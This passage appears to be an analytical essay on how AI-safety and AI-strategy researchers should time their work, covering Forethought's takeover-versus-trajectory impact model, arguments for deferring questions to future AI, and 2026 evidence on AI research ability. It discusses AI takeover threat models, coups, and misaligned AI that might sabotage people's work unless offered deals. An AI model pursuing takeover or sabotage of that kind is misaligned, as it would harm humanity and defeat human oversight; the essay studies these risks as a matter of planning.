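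Forethought's note separates two kinds of impact. Takeover impact is the reduction in the probability of a takeover, multiplied by the value the future would have without one. Trajectory impact is the improvement in that value, multiplied by the probability of avoiding a takeover. Examples of trajectory impact include preventing AI-assisted coups and helping societies reason better about what is true. Many projects do some of both, but MacAskill and Taylor treat the two kinds separately for simplicity.

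A footnote in Forethought's newsletter version puts this in a formula. The gain from an action is

(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

Here P is the probability of avoiding a takeover, and K is the value of the future if humanity avoids one, on a scale from 0 (the value after a takeover) to 1 (the best achievable future). b marks the baseline, and x marks the result of the best available action. The first term is takeover impact, and the second is trajectory impact.

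Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding a takeover, and the future would then be worth 0.2. A project that raises the chance to 81% gains 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. A project that leaves the chance at 80% but raises the value to 0.21 gains 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008. The second project does four times as much good because it improves a future that is likely to happen, while the first adds a small chance of reaching a rather poor one. However, the second project might be much harder to carry out.

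MacAskill and Taylor compare three dates for the full automation of AI research and development:

- **End of 2027.** A leading American company very probably gets there first, and capabilities then rise fast, mostly through better software. The world looks much as it does today, with no binding international agreements on transformative AI. The safety community is fairly rich but cannot spend most of its money usefully in time.
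- **End of 2035.** The United States probably still leads, but China has a substantial chance of doing so. Systems at least as good as today's have had about a decade to spread through the economy, and governments and companies are more used to them.
- **End of 2045.** China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. The safety community has had almost 20 more years to learn and to gather resources, though it may lack good ways to use them.

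They expect AI progress after automation to be slower if automation comes later. AI can improve itself through better software, better chip designs or more chip production, and the faster of these processes will probably be automated first. If progress is hard enough to delay automation until 2045, it will probably also be hard afterwards. Slower progress would give institutions more warning, and people might have time to use large amounts of human-level AI labour before anything stronger exists.

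Each author estimated the value of the future without a takeover by guessing four probabilities for each date and multiplying them. Each guess assumes that humanity has already avoided a takeover and the failures in the rows above it. "Good-enough values" means that enough people with power start from values that careful reflection would turn into the right ones. Reflection or aggregation could fail if people lock in their values too early, or if groups with different values cannot make mutually beneficial deals.

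| Probability of | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power (fewer than 20 people controlling nearly everything) | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Empowering people with good-enough values | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16.0% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
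| Avoiding a failure of reflection or aggregation | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
| Resulting value of the future | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

Taylor's first row shows how the middle date ends up with the lowest risk. If AI research is automated by 2027, she gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage (a lead big enough to dominate everyone else), and a 22% risk of a coup if it does. She gives China a 10% chance of gaining that advantage, and about a 50% risk of extreme concentration of power if it does. The combined risk is about 24% (0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50). By 2035 the risk of a coup in the United States has fallen to 10%, and the combined risk is about 20%. By 2045 the combined risk has risen again, because China's chance of dominating has reached 50%.

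The future is worth 1.29 times as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 one on Taylor's figures (0.27 ÷ 0.21), and 1.54 times as much on MacAskill's. Focusing on the 2027 scenario is therefore better only if the work would reduce takeover risk by at least 29% more there on Taylor's figures, or 54% more on MacAskill's. For example, a project that would remove one percentage point of risk in a 2035 world would have to remove about 1.3 or 1.5 points in a 2027 world.

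The authors also calculate that people should prioritize 2045 over 2035 only if the work would reduce risk by 93% more (Taylor) or 58% more (MacAskill). Taylor's figure looks like a mistake, because her four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not the 0.14 given in the note. Correcting this would lower the 93% to about 75% but wouldn't change the comparison between 2027 and 2035.

Neither ratio is big enough to cancel a strong case for early work. If Levin's multiplier of 3 describes how much more risk a person can remove before 2029, dividing it by 1.29 or 1.54 still leaves 2.3 or 1.9, well above the 1.2 at which his verdict on the master's degree changes. MacAskill and Taylor's correction matters more to people who think early work has only a slight advantage.

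### How far to trust the estimate

MacAskill and Taylor call their work a rough research note and say that a slightly different model, or the same guesses made on another day, could easily have put the 2027 scenario first. They at first thought the future would probably be more valuable if AI came later, because early arrival seemed so chaotic, but they became much less sure after considering China's better chances at later dates. They think the numbers matter less than the idea that a planner should count the value of the future as well as the reduction in risk.

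Their caution is justified, because the result depends mostly on the guesses they trust least. Based on the first two rows of the table alone, the 2035 scenario would be only 4% (Taylor) or 6% (MacAskill) more valuable than the 2027 one. Nearly all the rest of the difference comes from the two rows about values and reflection. Taylor describes her numbers for both as "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is especially unsure about reflection.

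Taylor and MacAskill also disagree widely about these probabilities. Taylor thinks people with good-enough values have a better than even chance of gaining power, while MacAskill gives them less than one chance in five. The disagreement mostly cancels out when comparing dates, but it matters a great deal when comparing the two kinds of impact. If MacAskill is right, preventing a takeover in 2027 secures a future worth on average less than 5% of the best achievable one, so there is far more to gain by improving that future. Both also left out a fifth factor, the chance of reaching a near-best future even if everything in the table goes well, by setting it to 1 for every date. A lower figure would reduce the expected value further.

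### Why engineers, funders and philosophers get different advice

To reduce the risk of AI takeover, MacAskill and Taylor recommend that people who work on the problem and people who fund it focus on different arrival dates. They find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once would remove enough extra risk to pass the 30–50% test if AI arrives in 2027. If AI comes that soon, skilled people will be scarcer than money because there won't be time to hire and train many new researchers.

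Funders face the opposite problem. Tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in a year or two, but with more time funders could found organisations, start large projects and expand gradually. They might eventually be able to hire AI workers. Once an AI system can do a job, a funder can pay for as many equally skilled copies as the job needs, without recruiting anyone. The paper therefore suggests that funders plan for dates closer to 2035.

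MacAskill and Taylor tentatively suggest that people trying to improve the future in ways other than reducing takeover risk focus on dates like 2045. This work is useful only if humanity avoids a takeover, which they think is more likely if AI arrives later, when the world will know more and progress will probably be slower. They don't know whether such people could improve the future more in that case. The field would have more resources and understand the problem better, but it is close to today's leading AI companies and might have much less influence over a government project or one in China.

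This last piece of advice depends heavily on how likely a takeover is. If someone thinks humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding one even if AI comes early, a later date can raise that chance by a factor of at most 1.25, because no probability can exceed 100%. A modest loss of influence over AI projects would cancel that gain. If someone puts that chance at 20%, the factor could be as high as five, and the case for planning around late arrival becomes strong.

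These recommendations don't account for how likely each date is, a question MacAskill and Taylor deliberately set aside. A direct worker who thinks the 2035 scenario is three times as likely as the 2027 one has to triple the threshold. Work aimed at 2027 would then have to remove 3.9 times as much risk as work aimed at 2035 on Taylor's figures, or 4.6 times on MacAskill's. Someone who thinks 2027 is more likely can prefer work aimed at that date even if it would remove slightly less risk.

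### Leverage and foundational research

Much foundational research is meant to have trajectory impact. Moral philosophy about future generations may help people with power reflect well on what they want. Early theory about digital minds may keep a society that has avoided a takeover from unknowingly mistreating huge numbers of beings. These projects bear on the last two rows of MacAskill and Taylor's table, where the two see the most room for improvement. But the main purpose of alignment theory is to prevent a takeover, so the arguments for giving early arrival extra weight apply to it in full.

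This distinction matters a lot for slow projects. We can extend Levin's method to them by estimating how much of the total importance of decisions still lies ahead when a project's results arrive. The table below compares a slow project, assumed to help with every decision after its results arrive, with an alternative that helps with every decision from now on.

| Results arrive | Weight still ahead if leverage is the same at every date | How many times as good the project must be | Weight still ahead with Levin's multipliers | How many times as good it must then be |
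|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 85% | 1.2 | 56% | 1.8 |
| Spring 2031 | 71% | 1.4 | 43% | 2.3 |
| January 2033 | 60% | 1.7 | 32% | 3.1 |
| January 2037 | 40% | 2.5 | 13% | 7.8 |

These percentages replace the survival chance. Multiplying the two would count the same risk twice, because the importance that Greenblatt assigns to each period already reflects how soon he expects AI. The row for spring 2031 assumes that importance is spread evenly over 2029–2032.

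A ten-year programme in alignment theory starting at the beginning of 2027 belongs in the last column, and would have to be almost eight times as good as the immediate alternative. A ten-year programme on the ethics of digital minds would need to be only 2.5 times as good, if MacAskill and Taylor are right that trajectory work gets no extra leverage from early arrival. Their argument for giving such work extra weight at later dates is too tentative to include in the table, and including it would change the result less than removing the early premium does. For example, if leverage were 20% higher after 2036 than before, the 2.5 would fall only to about 2.3.

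Greenblatt recognises this exception. He is most sympathetic to the counterargument that a large share of all work should go into making the future better, beyond preventing disaster, and that such work has more leverage if AI comes late. He currently accepts neither claim but is very uncertain about both. A philosopher deciding whether to continue a slow project therefore has to settle a more specific question than when AI will arrive, namely how much of the achievable value depends on what people do after avoiding a takeover. If she thinks most of it does, she can largely ignore the early premium when she compares her project with other trajectory work. If she thinks avoiding a takeover would secure most of the value, her best alternative is probably direct safety work, and she should count the extra leverage that work has now.

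Levin also objects to research aimed at late arrival because a researcher who prepares for 2040 has to guess what AI development will look like by then, and may guess wrong. A master's degree, by contrast, remains useful in many different futures. Guessing wrong is less of a problem for abstract work, such as moral philosophy, which also goes out of date more slowly.

Even trajectory research can include urgent work. MacAskill and Taylor expect today's AI companies to take unusual concerns such as digital sentience more seriously than later developers might, because people who share those concerns already work in or with them. A researcher on digital minds could therefore rank her long theoretical project highest and still have good reason to spend the next few months writing practical advice for the companies.

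## Asking whether later AI systems could do the research instead

Even a project that is likely to finish in time may be a poor use of the next few years, because AI systems might soon do the same work faster or better. Deferring a question, which people who write about AI strategy often call "punting", means leaving it for those systems or for better-informed people to answer later. Research is superseded if AI or other people answer its question better before anyone needs the answer. Durable research, such as moral philosophy about future generations, is especially at risk of being superseded, because if its questions will be the same in ten years, they may be able to wait until then.

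### When a later start finishes first

Space enthusiasts have a puzzle called the wait calculation. A probe launched towards Alpha Centauri in 2025 would probably arrive after one launched in 2040, because propulsion will have improved so much in between. In January 2025, a technical AI safety researcher applied this reasoning to engineering-heavy research. AI was making code faster to write every year, so many projects would take far less work if they started later. The researcher suggested assuming that a project's coding time halves each year. On that assumption, a large project would take a quarter of the coding time if it started two years later, so anyone about to start one should explain why it has to happen this year.

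Suppose a project needs 36 months of coding with today's tools, and better tools halve that time each year. Someone who starts now and keeps today's tools finishes in month 36. Someone who waits a year needs 18 months and finishes in month 30. Someone who waits two years needs nine months and finishes in month 33. At this rate of improvement, waiting brings the finish forward only while the project would take more than about 17 months with the best tools available. Below that, each month of waiting shortens the work by less than a month.

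A probe can't change its engine on the way, but a researcher can adopt better tools halfway through a project. If coding speed doubles smoothly each year and the researcher always uses the latest tools, the figures change a good deal:

| Start | Finish with the tools available at the start | Finish with upgrades along the way | Months of work with upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | Month 36 | Month 19 | 19 |
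| In 12 months | Month 30 | Month 24 | 12 |
| In 24 months | Month 33 | Month 31 | 7 |

If researchers can upgrade to newer AI systems during a project, starting earlier means finishing earlier. Waiting still saves work, since a researcher who starts a year from now needs 12 months instead of 19 and can spend the intervening year on something else. So deferring makes sense if nobody needs the result before the later finish date and the researcher has something better to do in the meantime.

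The researcher who made the January 2025 argument reviewed the papers they had contributed to in 2024 and judged that half were mistimed. One had studied attacks on language models and defences against them, and its results depended heavily on models that were already outdated. The same study would take much less effort in 2026 and give more relevant results. The papers were successful by conventional standards, and some were heavily cited. The researcher also admitted that doing such work had made them better at research, which waiting would not have done.

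These savings apply only to the part of a project that AI speeds up. In early 2025 the author thought AI was improving more slowly at generating ideas than at writing code. A philosophy book might need four years of work, of which AI speeds up only a tenth, such as finding literature and checking references. If a year of AI progress halves the time for that part, waiting the year saves about two and a half months of work. The wait calculation therefore gives little reason to postpone slow conceptual research unless AI also gets better at the thinking.

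Many projects can be split between people and AI agents. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* suggests putting off projects that need a lot of research engineering until AI agents can carry out detailed plans written by human researchers.

### The argument for postponing late-stage questions

Owen Cotton-Barratt, Rose Hadshar and Lizka Vaintrob, of the research group Forethought, make a more ambitious case for deferring in *Which questions can’t we punt?*, published on 23 February 2026. It concerns AI strategy, the study of what people should do to make the arrival of advanced AI go well. The argument has four steps:

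1. AI strategy has more open questions than today's researchers have time to answer.
2. At some point, help from AI and growing human attention will give humanity far more capacity for this research.
3. Work that someone adds today may then turn out to be worth orders of magnitude less, unless it is useful before that point or makes the AI help better or earlier.
4. Strategy researchers should therefore give priority to decisions that people will have to make before then.

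One paper defines an early period that ends a month or two after the capacity for strategic research reaches 100 times today's. Its guess is that this is about five years away, and perhaps anywhere from 1.5 to 15. The extra month or two gives the new capacity time to produce results. At 100 times today's rate, the field would do in a month what now takes about eight years.

The length of this period depends on how soon AI becomes good at strategic research in particular. If that happens late, a great deal may happen first, and people will have to think it through with little help from AI. The authors don't know how late it will be, but they expect the period to end before superintelligence arrives unless takeoff is very abrupt. They generally assume fairly continuous progress, with small transformations coming before the corresponding big ones. They also expect people closer in time to the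 later decisions to see them more clearly.

The third step relies on diminishing returns. A common assumption is that each doubling of the total work on a question adds the same amount of value, so an extra year of work is worth a hundredth as much when the total is 100 times as large. But even at 100 times the current rate, research takes time to make the total 100 times as large. Suppose the field has done five years' worth of work at today's rate and does five more before its capacity jumps. Two months at the new rate would add about 17 years' worth, raising the total from 10 to 27. If a decision had to be made then, an extra piece of work done today would keep about 37% of its value (10 ÷ 27). If the decision could wait another year, the total would reach 127, and the extra work would keep only 8%. The argument is therefore much stronger for questions that can wait well beyond the jump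 than for those that must be settled soon after it.

The jump might also be much smaller. Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?*, expects people to have trouble using AI for safety and security work. He calls it "quite optimistic" to suppose that AI multiplies progress by 3 in one year and by 10 in another. On a simple count, this would add 11 years' worth of work, but he thinks delays and other difficulties might remove half the benefit, leaving about six. If a field had six years' work behind it, six more would halve the value of an extra piece of work done today. That is much less than a hundredfold cut, although Greenblatt's estimate covers only two years and a different kind of research.

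Cotton-Barratt and colleagues want a good share of strategy research, but not all of it, to follow their approach. They also see a place for people who think hard about the whole future and for people who follow their curiosity. Even when they think a question can wait, they often recommend a low-effort first-pass answer, partly in case they are wrong.

One commenter pointed out that strategy is unusually easy to defer because it consists almost entirely of thinking. Monitoring for new diseases and building defences against them also need other inputs, some with unavoidable delays. Deferring this work is riskier, especially if events later move fast.

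### Which questions to postpone and which to keep

The paper gives priority mostly to questions about the next few years: how AI will affect institutions, whether misaligned AI or coups are serious dangers before superintelligence, which of society's checks and balances will stop working as AI takes on a larger role, and which early choices will be hard to reverse. It looks further ahead only to find out what position the world should be in when the early period ends, and suggests mostly stopping around the point when the world economy has grown a hundredfold. It expresses doubt that anyone can reason backwards to trustworthy conclusions from beyond that point.

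For areas that mainly concern later stages, they assume by default that a question should wait unless there is a specific reason to work on it now. They don't think it is enough for the area to be important and neglected. The table gives their tentative verdicts. Acausal trade, in the last row, is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate or affect each other but can each predict how the other will choose.

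| Area | Postpone | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Designing legal systems for people who live alongside superintelligent agents | Rules for managing weaker AI systems; what legal systems do for society now and whether other institutions could do it |
| Aligning and governing superintelligence | Plans that assume superintelligence arrives in a world otherwise much like today's | Dangers from earlier misaligned systems; systems safe enough to trust with later problems; better concepts of alignment |
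| Coups | Defences against coups that only very strong AI would make possible | Nearer-term coups; coalitions against later ones; precedents that could affect later risks |
| Space governance | How to divide up galaxies and enforce the division | Concepts and coalitions that could help later; some study of what may happen in the middle of the transition |
| Deals with AI systems | Exactly which goals would lead a misaligned AI to accept a deal instead of sabotaging people's work | Whether AI systems able to make deals will exist before people want to make them |
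| AI welfare | Which ways of deploying AI improve its welfare; exactly how companies should respond to what AI systems report about themselves | Provisional protections; when AI systems might start to matter morally; which decisions would be hard to reverse |
| Acausal trade | Detailed arguments about what to do | Conceptual foundations; cases in which it could matter early |

The authors think it can be useful in every area to ask when the issue is likely to arise, because this helps in deciding what can wait.

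These verdicts depend on background views that the authors say they don't defend. Their advice on AI welfare, for example, assumes that large numbers of morally significant AI systems are not about to appear. One commenter agreed that the detailed questions in that row can wait, but thought other work on AI welfare was much more worth doing now. The commenter mainly wanted to keep bad norms from becoming fixed or, more ambitiously, to establish good, undemanding ones. The authors would keep some of this work too, so they and the commenter disagree partly about how much of it to do.

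The table sorts questions within a field, so a single long project can include questions from both sides. A ten-year programme on the ethics of digital minds might begin by asking what kind of thing could have moral status and when such things might exist. It could leave detailed rules for AI companies until the systems those rules would cover are closer to being built.

### Why conceptual foundations are exempt

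Much slow research consists of working out concepts. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give this work high priority even though it informs decisions less directly, partly because clearer concepts help with the urgent questions. For example, understanding how AI will affect checks and balances first requires a good account of what those checks do, and the usual account relies on assumptions that AI may make false.

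Their other reason is that AI might learn to do strategic research within existing concepts before it can come up with good new ones. People would then have a great deal of AI labour but still need to supply the concepts, so conceptual work done now would stay useful for longer and make that labour more productive. An example from the table is the question of what an AI system's welfare would belong to. It could be a model, one running copy of it, or a character the model plays. If people framed that question badly, AI systems might do a vast amount of research on the wrong candidate.

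This reason holds only if AI lags behind at forming concepts. If the two abilities arrive together, the only reason left is the benefit to urgent questions. The exemption also doesn't cover everything that people call foundational. The paper concedes that some foundational questions take longer to produce useful answers, so even those about the immediate future may not be worth pursuing if the answers would come too late to help.

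A commenter was sceptical of the exemption, though they admitted this might be a kneejerk reaction to the word "ontology". They thought conceptual work was the slowest to do and the hardest to evaluate, and saw no obvious way to prioritise slow work that is hard for AI and not urgent, other than trying to make AI better at it. Another commenter guessed the authors would answer that better concepts might encourage safer approaches to building AI, clarify the risks of organisations that combine people and AI, and help identify what conditions at the end of the early period would be favourable. A researcher who can name such a use has a better claim to the exemption than one who can only say that the work is fundamental.

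### A discount on each topic's value

In the leading comment on the argument for postponing, Toby Ord agrees that it works if people can be certain which topics will receive more than 100 times as much work before anyone needs the results. But he thinks people are usually very uncertain about this, and that the uncertainty substantially weakens the case for switching topics.

Suppose a late-stage topic has a 50% chance of receiving over 100 times as much work later, and a 50% chance of receiving no appreciable extra work. Ord gives several ways in which the extra work could fail to appear. A company that has an intelligence explosion might not use its AI for this research, AI might improve more slowly at the kind of thinking the topic needs, or people might need the answer sooner than they expected. If we take the later work to be exactly 100 times as much, work done today keeps all of its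 value in one case and 1% in the other:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505

A 50% chance of being superseded roughly halves the topic's value. A 90% chance cuts it almost tenfold, to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109 of its original value.

As with the discount for lateness, Ord thinks a person's options often differ enough in usefulness to outweigh a halving of one option's expected value. A philosopher might be three times as useful on a late-stage topic as on the best urgent one. With a 50% chance that AI supersedes the late-stage work, she would still be 1.5 times as useful there. With a 90% chance, she would be only 0.3 times as useful and should switch. The chance of being superseded is therefore an important factor in her choice, but it doesn't rule the topic out by itself.

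Ord's example assumes either overwhelming AI help or none, and he isn't sure how best to relax that assumption. One way is to add a middle case. Suppose a topic has equal chances of receiving no extra work, enough to double the total, and enough to multiply it by 100. Today's work would keep all of its value in the first case, half in the second and 1% in the third, for an average of about 50%. If the middle case were a tenfold increase instead, the average would be about 37%. Modest AI help preserves much of the value of earlier work, so a forecast needs to cover how much help will come as well as whether it will come.

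Anyone who has already discounted a project because it may finish too late could easily count the same risk twice. Suppose a book has a 20% chance of appearing after AI arrives, and its author thinks there is a 50% chance overall that AI will supersede it. If that 50% includes the cases in which AI arrives before the book appears, the book keeps half its expected value. Multiplying the 80% chance that the book appears in time by 50% would give 40%, which is too low.

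### Dividing a field's effort

Ord shows how to apply the discount when a whole field splits its effort between topics. He makes the common assumption that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of the effort on a topic adds the same value. Let xᵢ be the total effort on topic i, including past work. Let wᵢ be the topic's remaining weight, which is its importance multiplied by the chance that AI does not supersede it. The value of all the work on the topic is then wᵢ × log xᵢ, and an extra hour adds value in proportion to wᵢ ÷ xᵢ.

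The field gains by moving hours from topics where an hour adds less value to topics where it adds more. These gains run out when wᵢ ÷ xᵢ is the same for every topic, which means effort is proportional to remaining weight. For example, three equally important topics with 0%, 50% and 90% chances of being superseded have weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.1. These add up to 1.6, so the first topic gets 1 ÷ 1.6 = 62.5% of the total effort, and the others get 31.25% and 6.25%.

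| Chance of being superseded | Remaining weight | Share of effort with logarithmic returns | Share with square-root returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 62.5% | 79% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 31.25% | 20% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 6.25% | 1% |

The last column shows the shares if value instead grows with the square root of effort. Returns then diminish more slowly and effort should be proportional to the square of the weight, so the field concentrates on the safest topic. If returns did not diminish at all, that topic should get all the effort. Ord's shares are therefore only as reliable as the assumption of logarithmic returns, which people often make for neglected problems but seldom check by measurement.

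Because the shares include past work, new effort may have to be split quite differently. Suppose a field will have 160 researcher-years in total and has already spent 40: 5 on the first topic, 5 on the second and 30 on the third. The third topic has already passed its target of 10, so it should get no more. The other two should split the remaining 130, which includes the 10 already spent on them, in a ratio of two to one. The first would then get about 82 new researcher-years and the second about 38. If nobody had worked on the third topic yet, it should get 10 researcher-years, despite the 90% chance that AI will supersede that work.

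Ord thinks this supports going beyond the low-effort first-pass answers that Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors recommend and doing more late-stage work, especially on topics that look more important or more tractable. Whether it supports doing more late-stage work than people do now depends on how much they have already done, which his calculation does not estimate.

### Planning for worlds without AI help

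Cotton-Barratt accepted Ord's arithmetic but doubted that a discount was the best way to look at the problem. Late-stage work done now matters mainly in worlds where AI help with the topic doesn't arrive in time. He thought researchers should picture those worlds explicitly and ask whether they have more or less leverage there than in other worlds.

Ord's discount for the chance of being superseded could disappear or grow, depending on how much a project would achieve in the worlds without AI help. With a 50% chance, the project keeps its full value if it would achieve twice as much in those worlds as Ord's calculation assumes. With a 90% chance, it would have to achieve ten times as much. Cotton-Barratt thinks worlds without timely help look significantly worse, but that we could have either more or less leverage over them. He was unsure which way the considerations balance.

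Ord agreed that planning for worlds where advanced AI advice doesn't come in time is technically correct. He thinks this is fairly easy once a project is under way, because the researcher can work as if no such advice will come. It is harder when someone is still choosing between topics. Planning this way may also change what a project produces. For example, a scholar of space law who expects officials to have no good AI advisers might write a short manual that they could apply without help, and leave out a survey that AI could easily produce if it were available.

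They also disagreed about how confident anyone can be that AI help will arrive. Ord finds it hard to be more than 90% confident for most topics. Outside researchers might not have access to the best tools, people might need the answer early so that the idea has time to spread, and AI might improve rapidly at engineering well before it does at philosophy.

Cotton-Barratt thinks more than 90% is often reasonable. In something like a technological singularity, progress would be enormous in many areas, and some things people will eventually want to do are far harder than others. He thinks it is a fairly safe bet that people will do useful things once they have become very easy, though not necessarily as soon as they become possible. He compares this to the time before the industrial revolution, when people could reasonably have predicted that humanity would have far more capacity to think about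 space strategy before anyone went to the Moon.

That comparison works best for topics like dividing up galaxies, where the decision depends on a hard engineering feat that should come well after AI gets good at research. It works less well for AI welfare, because companies decide how to treat their AI systems whenever they deploy them, and the same advance might make those systems both morally important and useful as researchers. A very high probability that AI could do the research in time is therefore easier to defend for dividing up galaxies than for AI welfare.

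Small differences in the chance that a topic will be superseded matter a great deal when that chance is already high. Raising it from 90% to 99% lowers the topic's remaining weight from 0.1 to 0.01, which in the three-topic example reduces its share of effort from 6.25% to about 0.7%. The same nine-point rise from 50% to 59% lowers the weight only from 0.5 to 0.41. Few people can tell a 90% chance from a 99% chance by intuition, so anyone who would abandon a topic because they put the chance at 99% should be able to explain why each of Ord's possible failures is unlikely for that topic.

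Such failures could also affect many topics at once. If AI companies kept their best systems to themselves, outside researchers would lose AI help with law, welfare and space governance. A field that had already put some effort into each topic would then be much better off than one that had relied on AI for all of them. Cotton-Barratt expects good AI tools for strategy to exist before the most radical changes, because they are obvious things to build and people will want them, but he would base only part of the field's effort on that expectation.

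### Preparing to hand the research over

Cotton-Barratt also suggested that researchers may be able to make AI help arrive in time when it otherwise wouldn't, and Ord agreed that this could be important. This work has an advantage over research on any single late-stage question, since a good AI research assistant could help with all of them. One early question on the authors' list is how to ensure that the first capable systems really help researchers instead of "burying us in convincing-seeming slop".

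A commenter gave a related reason to do some research that AI could later take over. Doing the research teaches people what good work on the question looks like and how to automate it, just as managers find it easier to hire for a job they know how to do. A philosopher who has spent a few months on a problem can more easily spot a fluent but empty answer to it. This reason supports a short project more than a ten-year one, because she probably learns much of what she needs for judging answers early on.

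The same commenter wondered whether Forethought should do strategy research at all, or should concentrate on making sure the handover to future AI systems goes well. They acknowledged that the two might hardly differ in practice, since the best way to prepare for the handover might be to do a lot of strategy research and use the results as training data. But they thought the two aims conflicted at least somewhat.

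Working only on the handover would still leave people facing the early decisions that cannot wait for it, and they would have little to fall back on if it came late or went badly. But a strategy team that does no work on the handover is relying on others to prepare the systems needed to answer its deferred questions.

Some work on the handover could also speed up AI in general. A reader of the January 2025 argument asked whether it was really a case for accelerating AI, since anyone who postpones a space launch has reason to spend the time improving the engines. But if a tool makes AI better at both strategy and building more capable AI, the decisions that the strategy is meant to inform may arrive sooner. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors avoid part of this problem by asking for differential progress, in which AI's skill at strategic research improves faster, relative to its other abilities,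 than it otherwise would.

Another reader thought the argument favoured preparing for a final sprint on safety just before AI becomes too strong to control, when the tools will be at their best. They felt torn, because people might pass that point without noticing.

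## Checking how much of this research AI can do now

Deferring research works only if AI becomes good at conceptual, strategic and philosophical research before people need the answers. Some of the most informative results from 2026 come from the neighbouring fields of machine learning, software and mathematics, and many are AI companies' reports on their own systems.

### An independent test on unpublished papers

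In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues took one research question from each of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public. They gave each question to an AI agent, a language model that can run programs and use the web by itself. One question was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a table of data has drifted from the kind a model can handle. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model (Claude Opus 4.8) and extra computing power for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as if it were a conference submission.

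Both graders rejected what they read, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agents had reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and run hundreds of experiments with almost no technical help. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The agents failed at deciding what to do with their results. The graders found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents dropped these hypotheses after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other ruled out six approaches within 14 hours and, with 110 hours left, started writing a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. The agents also consulted AI reviewers, which identified many of the faults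 that the human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither agent started again, and both left more than half of their model budget unspent.

Conceptual research depends heavily on the abilities that were missing. A philosopher who meets a counterexample to her theory has to decide whether to repair the theory, give it up or doubt the counterexample, and she can't run an experiment to settle the question.

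Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. Some members of the core team have also said publicly that runaway AI self-improvement is unlikely to come soon, which they disclose as a possible bias. But most of the failures recurred when the team gave one of the questions to a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities at AI research. Opus 4.8 had done worse in earlier trials without extended reasoning, so better models may well do better.

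Such gaps can close quickly. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems scored about 20% in 2024 on a benchmark that tests whether they can reproduce the results of published papers, given the code and data. Fifteen months later they had reached the top of the benchmark.

### What the companies report about their own research

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as AI that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday.

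OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge how often agents succeeded at the tasks its researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. The figures include only tasks whose outcome the classifier could establish, which excludes questions such as how much a foundation should spend on future generations. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output, and people still chose the research priorities. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

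Anthropic's figures, which are also self-reported, show a similar division of labour. Its R&D Automation Index runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26% of the company's AI research and development had reached AL4 by August, up from less than 1% in February. None had reached AL5, where the system would also have to identify the problem and decide how to address it, which are the first steps in priorities research.

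Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that the industry has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's earlier evidence on this subject in an outside review. It thought a staff survey in the company's February risk report showed little, partly because of its sample size and framing. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked in the report how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. Self-reports can therefore be wrong in either direction.

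One of Anthropic's measures comes closer to research judgment. According to a summary by gentic.news, in 51% of cases in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, the company's best model chose a better next step in a research session than the human had. This is evidence against assuming AI judgment will lag far behind AI engineering. But a session already has a goal, and people can often see fairly soon whether a step helped. Claude had a 76% success rate on the hardest open-ended tasks in May, according to the same summary, although Kirgis and colleagues note that a language model judged Anthropic's open-ended sessions.

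### Seven hundred mathematics manuscripts

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence that AI can now do original research. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and most results came from a fixed procedure and a modest amount of computing, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so these numbers don't give a success rate.

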